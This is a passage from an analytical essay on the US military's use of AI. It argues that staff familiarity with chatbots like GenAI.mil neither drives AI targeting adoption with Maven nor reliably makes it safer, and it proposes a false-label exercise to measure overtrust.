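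Familiarity with chatbots is unlikely to be a main reason the military uses AI in combat. Maven's user base was doubling every six months before GenAI.mil existed, and commanders adopted it because it found targets faster. Michael himself put more weight on the enemy, saying that in a major conflict over Taiwan the military would use AI "much differently" and could take much more risk. If he is right, a war would change how the military uses AI far more than another million chatbot users would.

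The argument that familiarity with AI makes military use safer is even weaker. Office work does let people learn at little risk that AI makes mistakes, and someone who has caught Gemini inventing a regulation may be slower to trust a confident summary of enemy plans. But that experience covers only one kind of error and doesn't teach anyone to tell whether the vehicle in the yellow box is a missile launcher or a fuel truck.

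Good experiences with AI could even do harm if people who have stopped checking its office summaries also stop checking its output in combat, where a mistake can kill people and can't be corrected the next day like a bad memo.

The department could test which effect is stronger by mixing some false labels with the real ones in a targeting exercise and comparing how many are caught by regular GenAI.mil users and by colleagues who don't use it regularly. The two groups would need similar training and experience with Maven, because the officers keenest on chatbots may also know the targeting software best.
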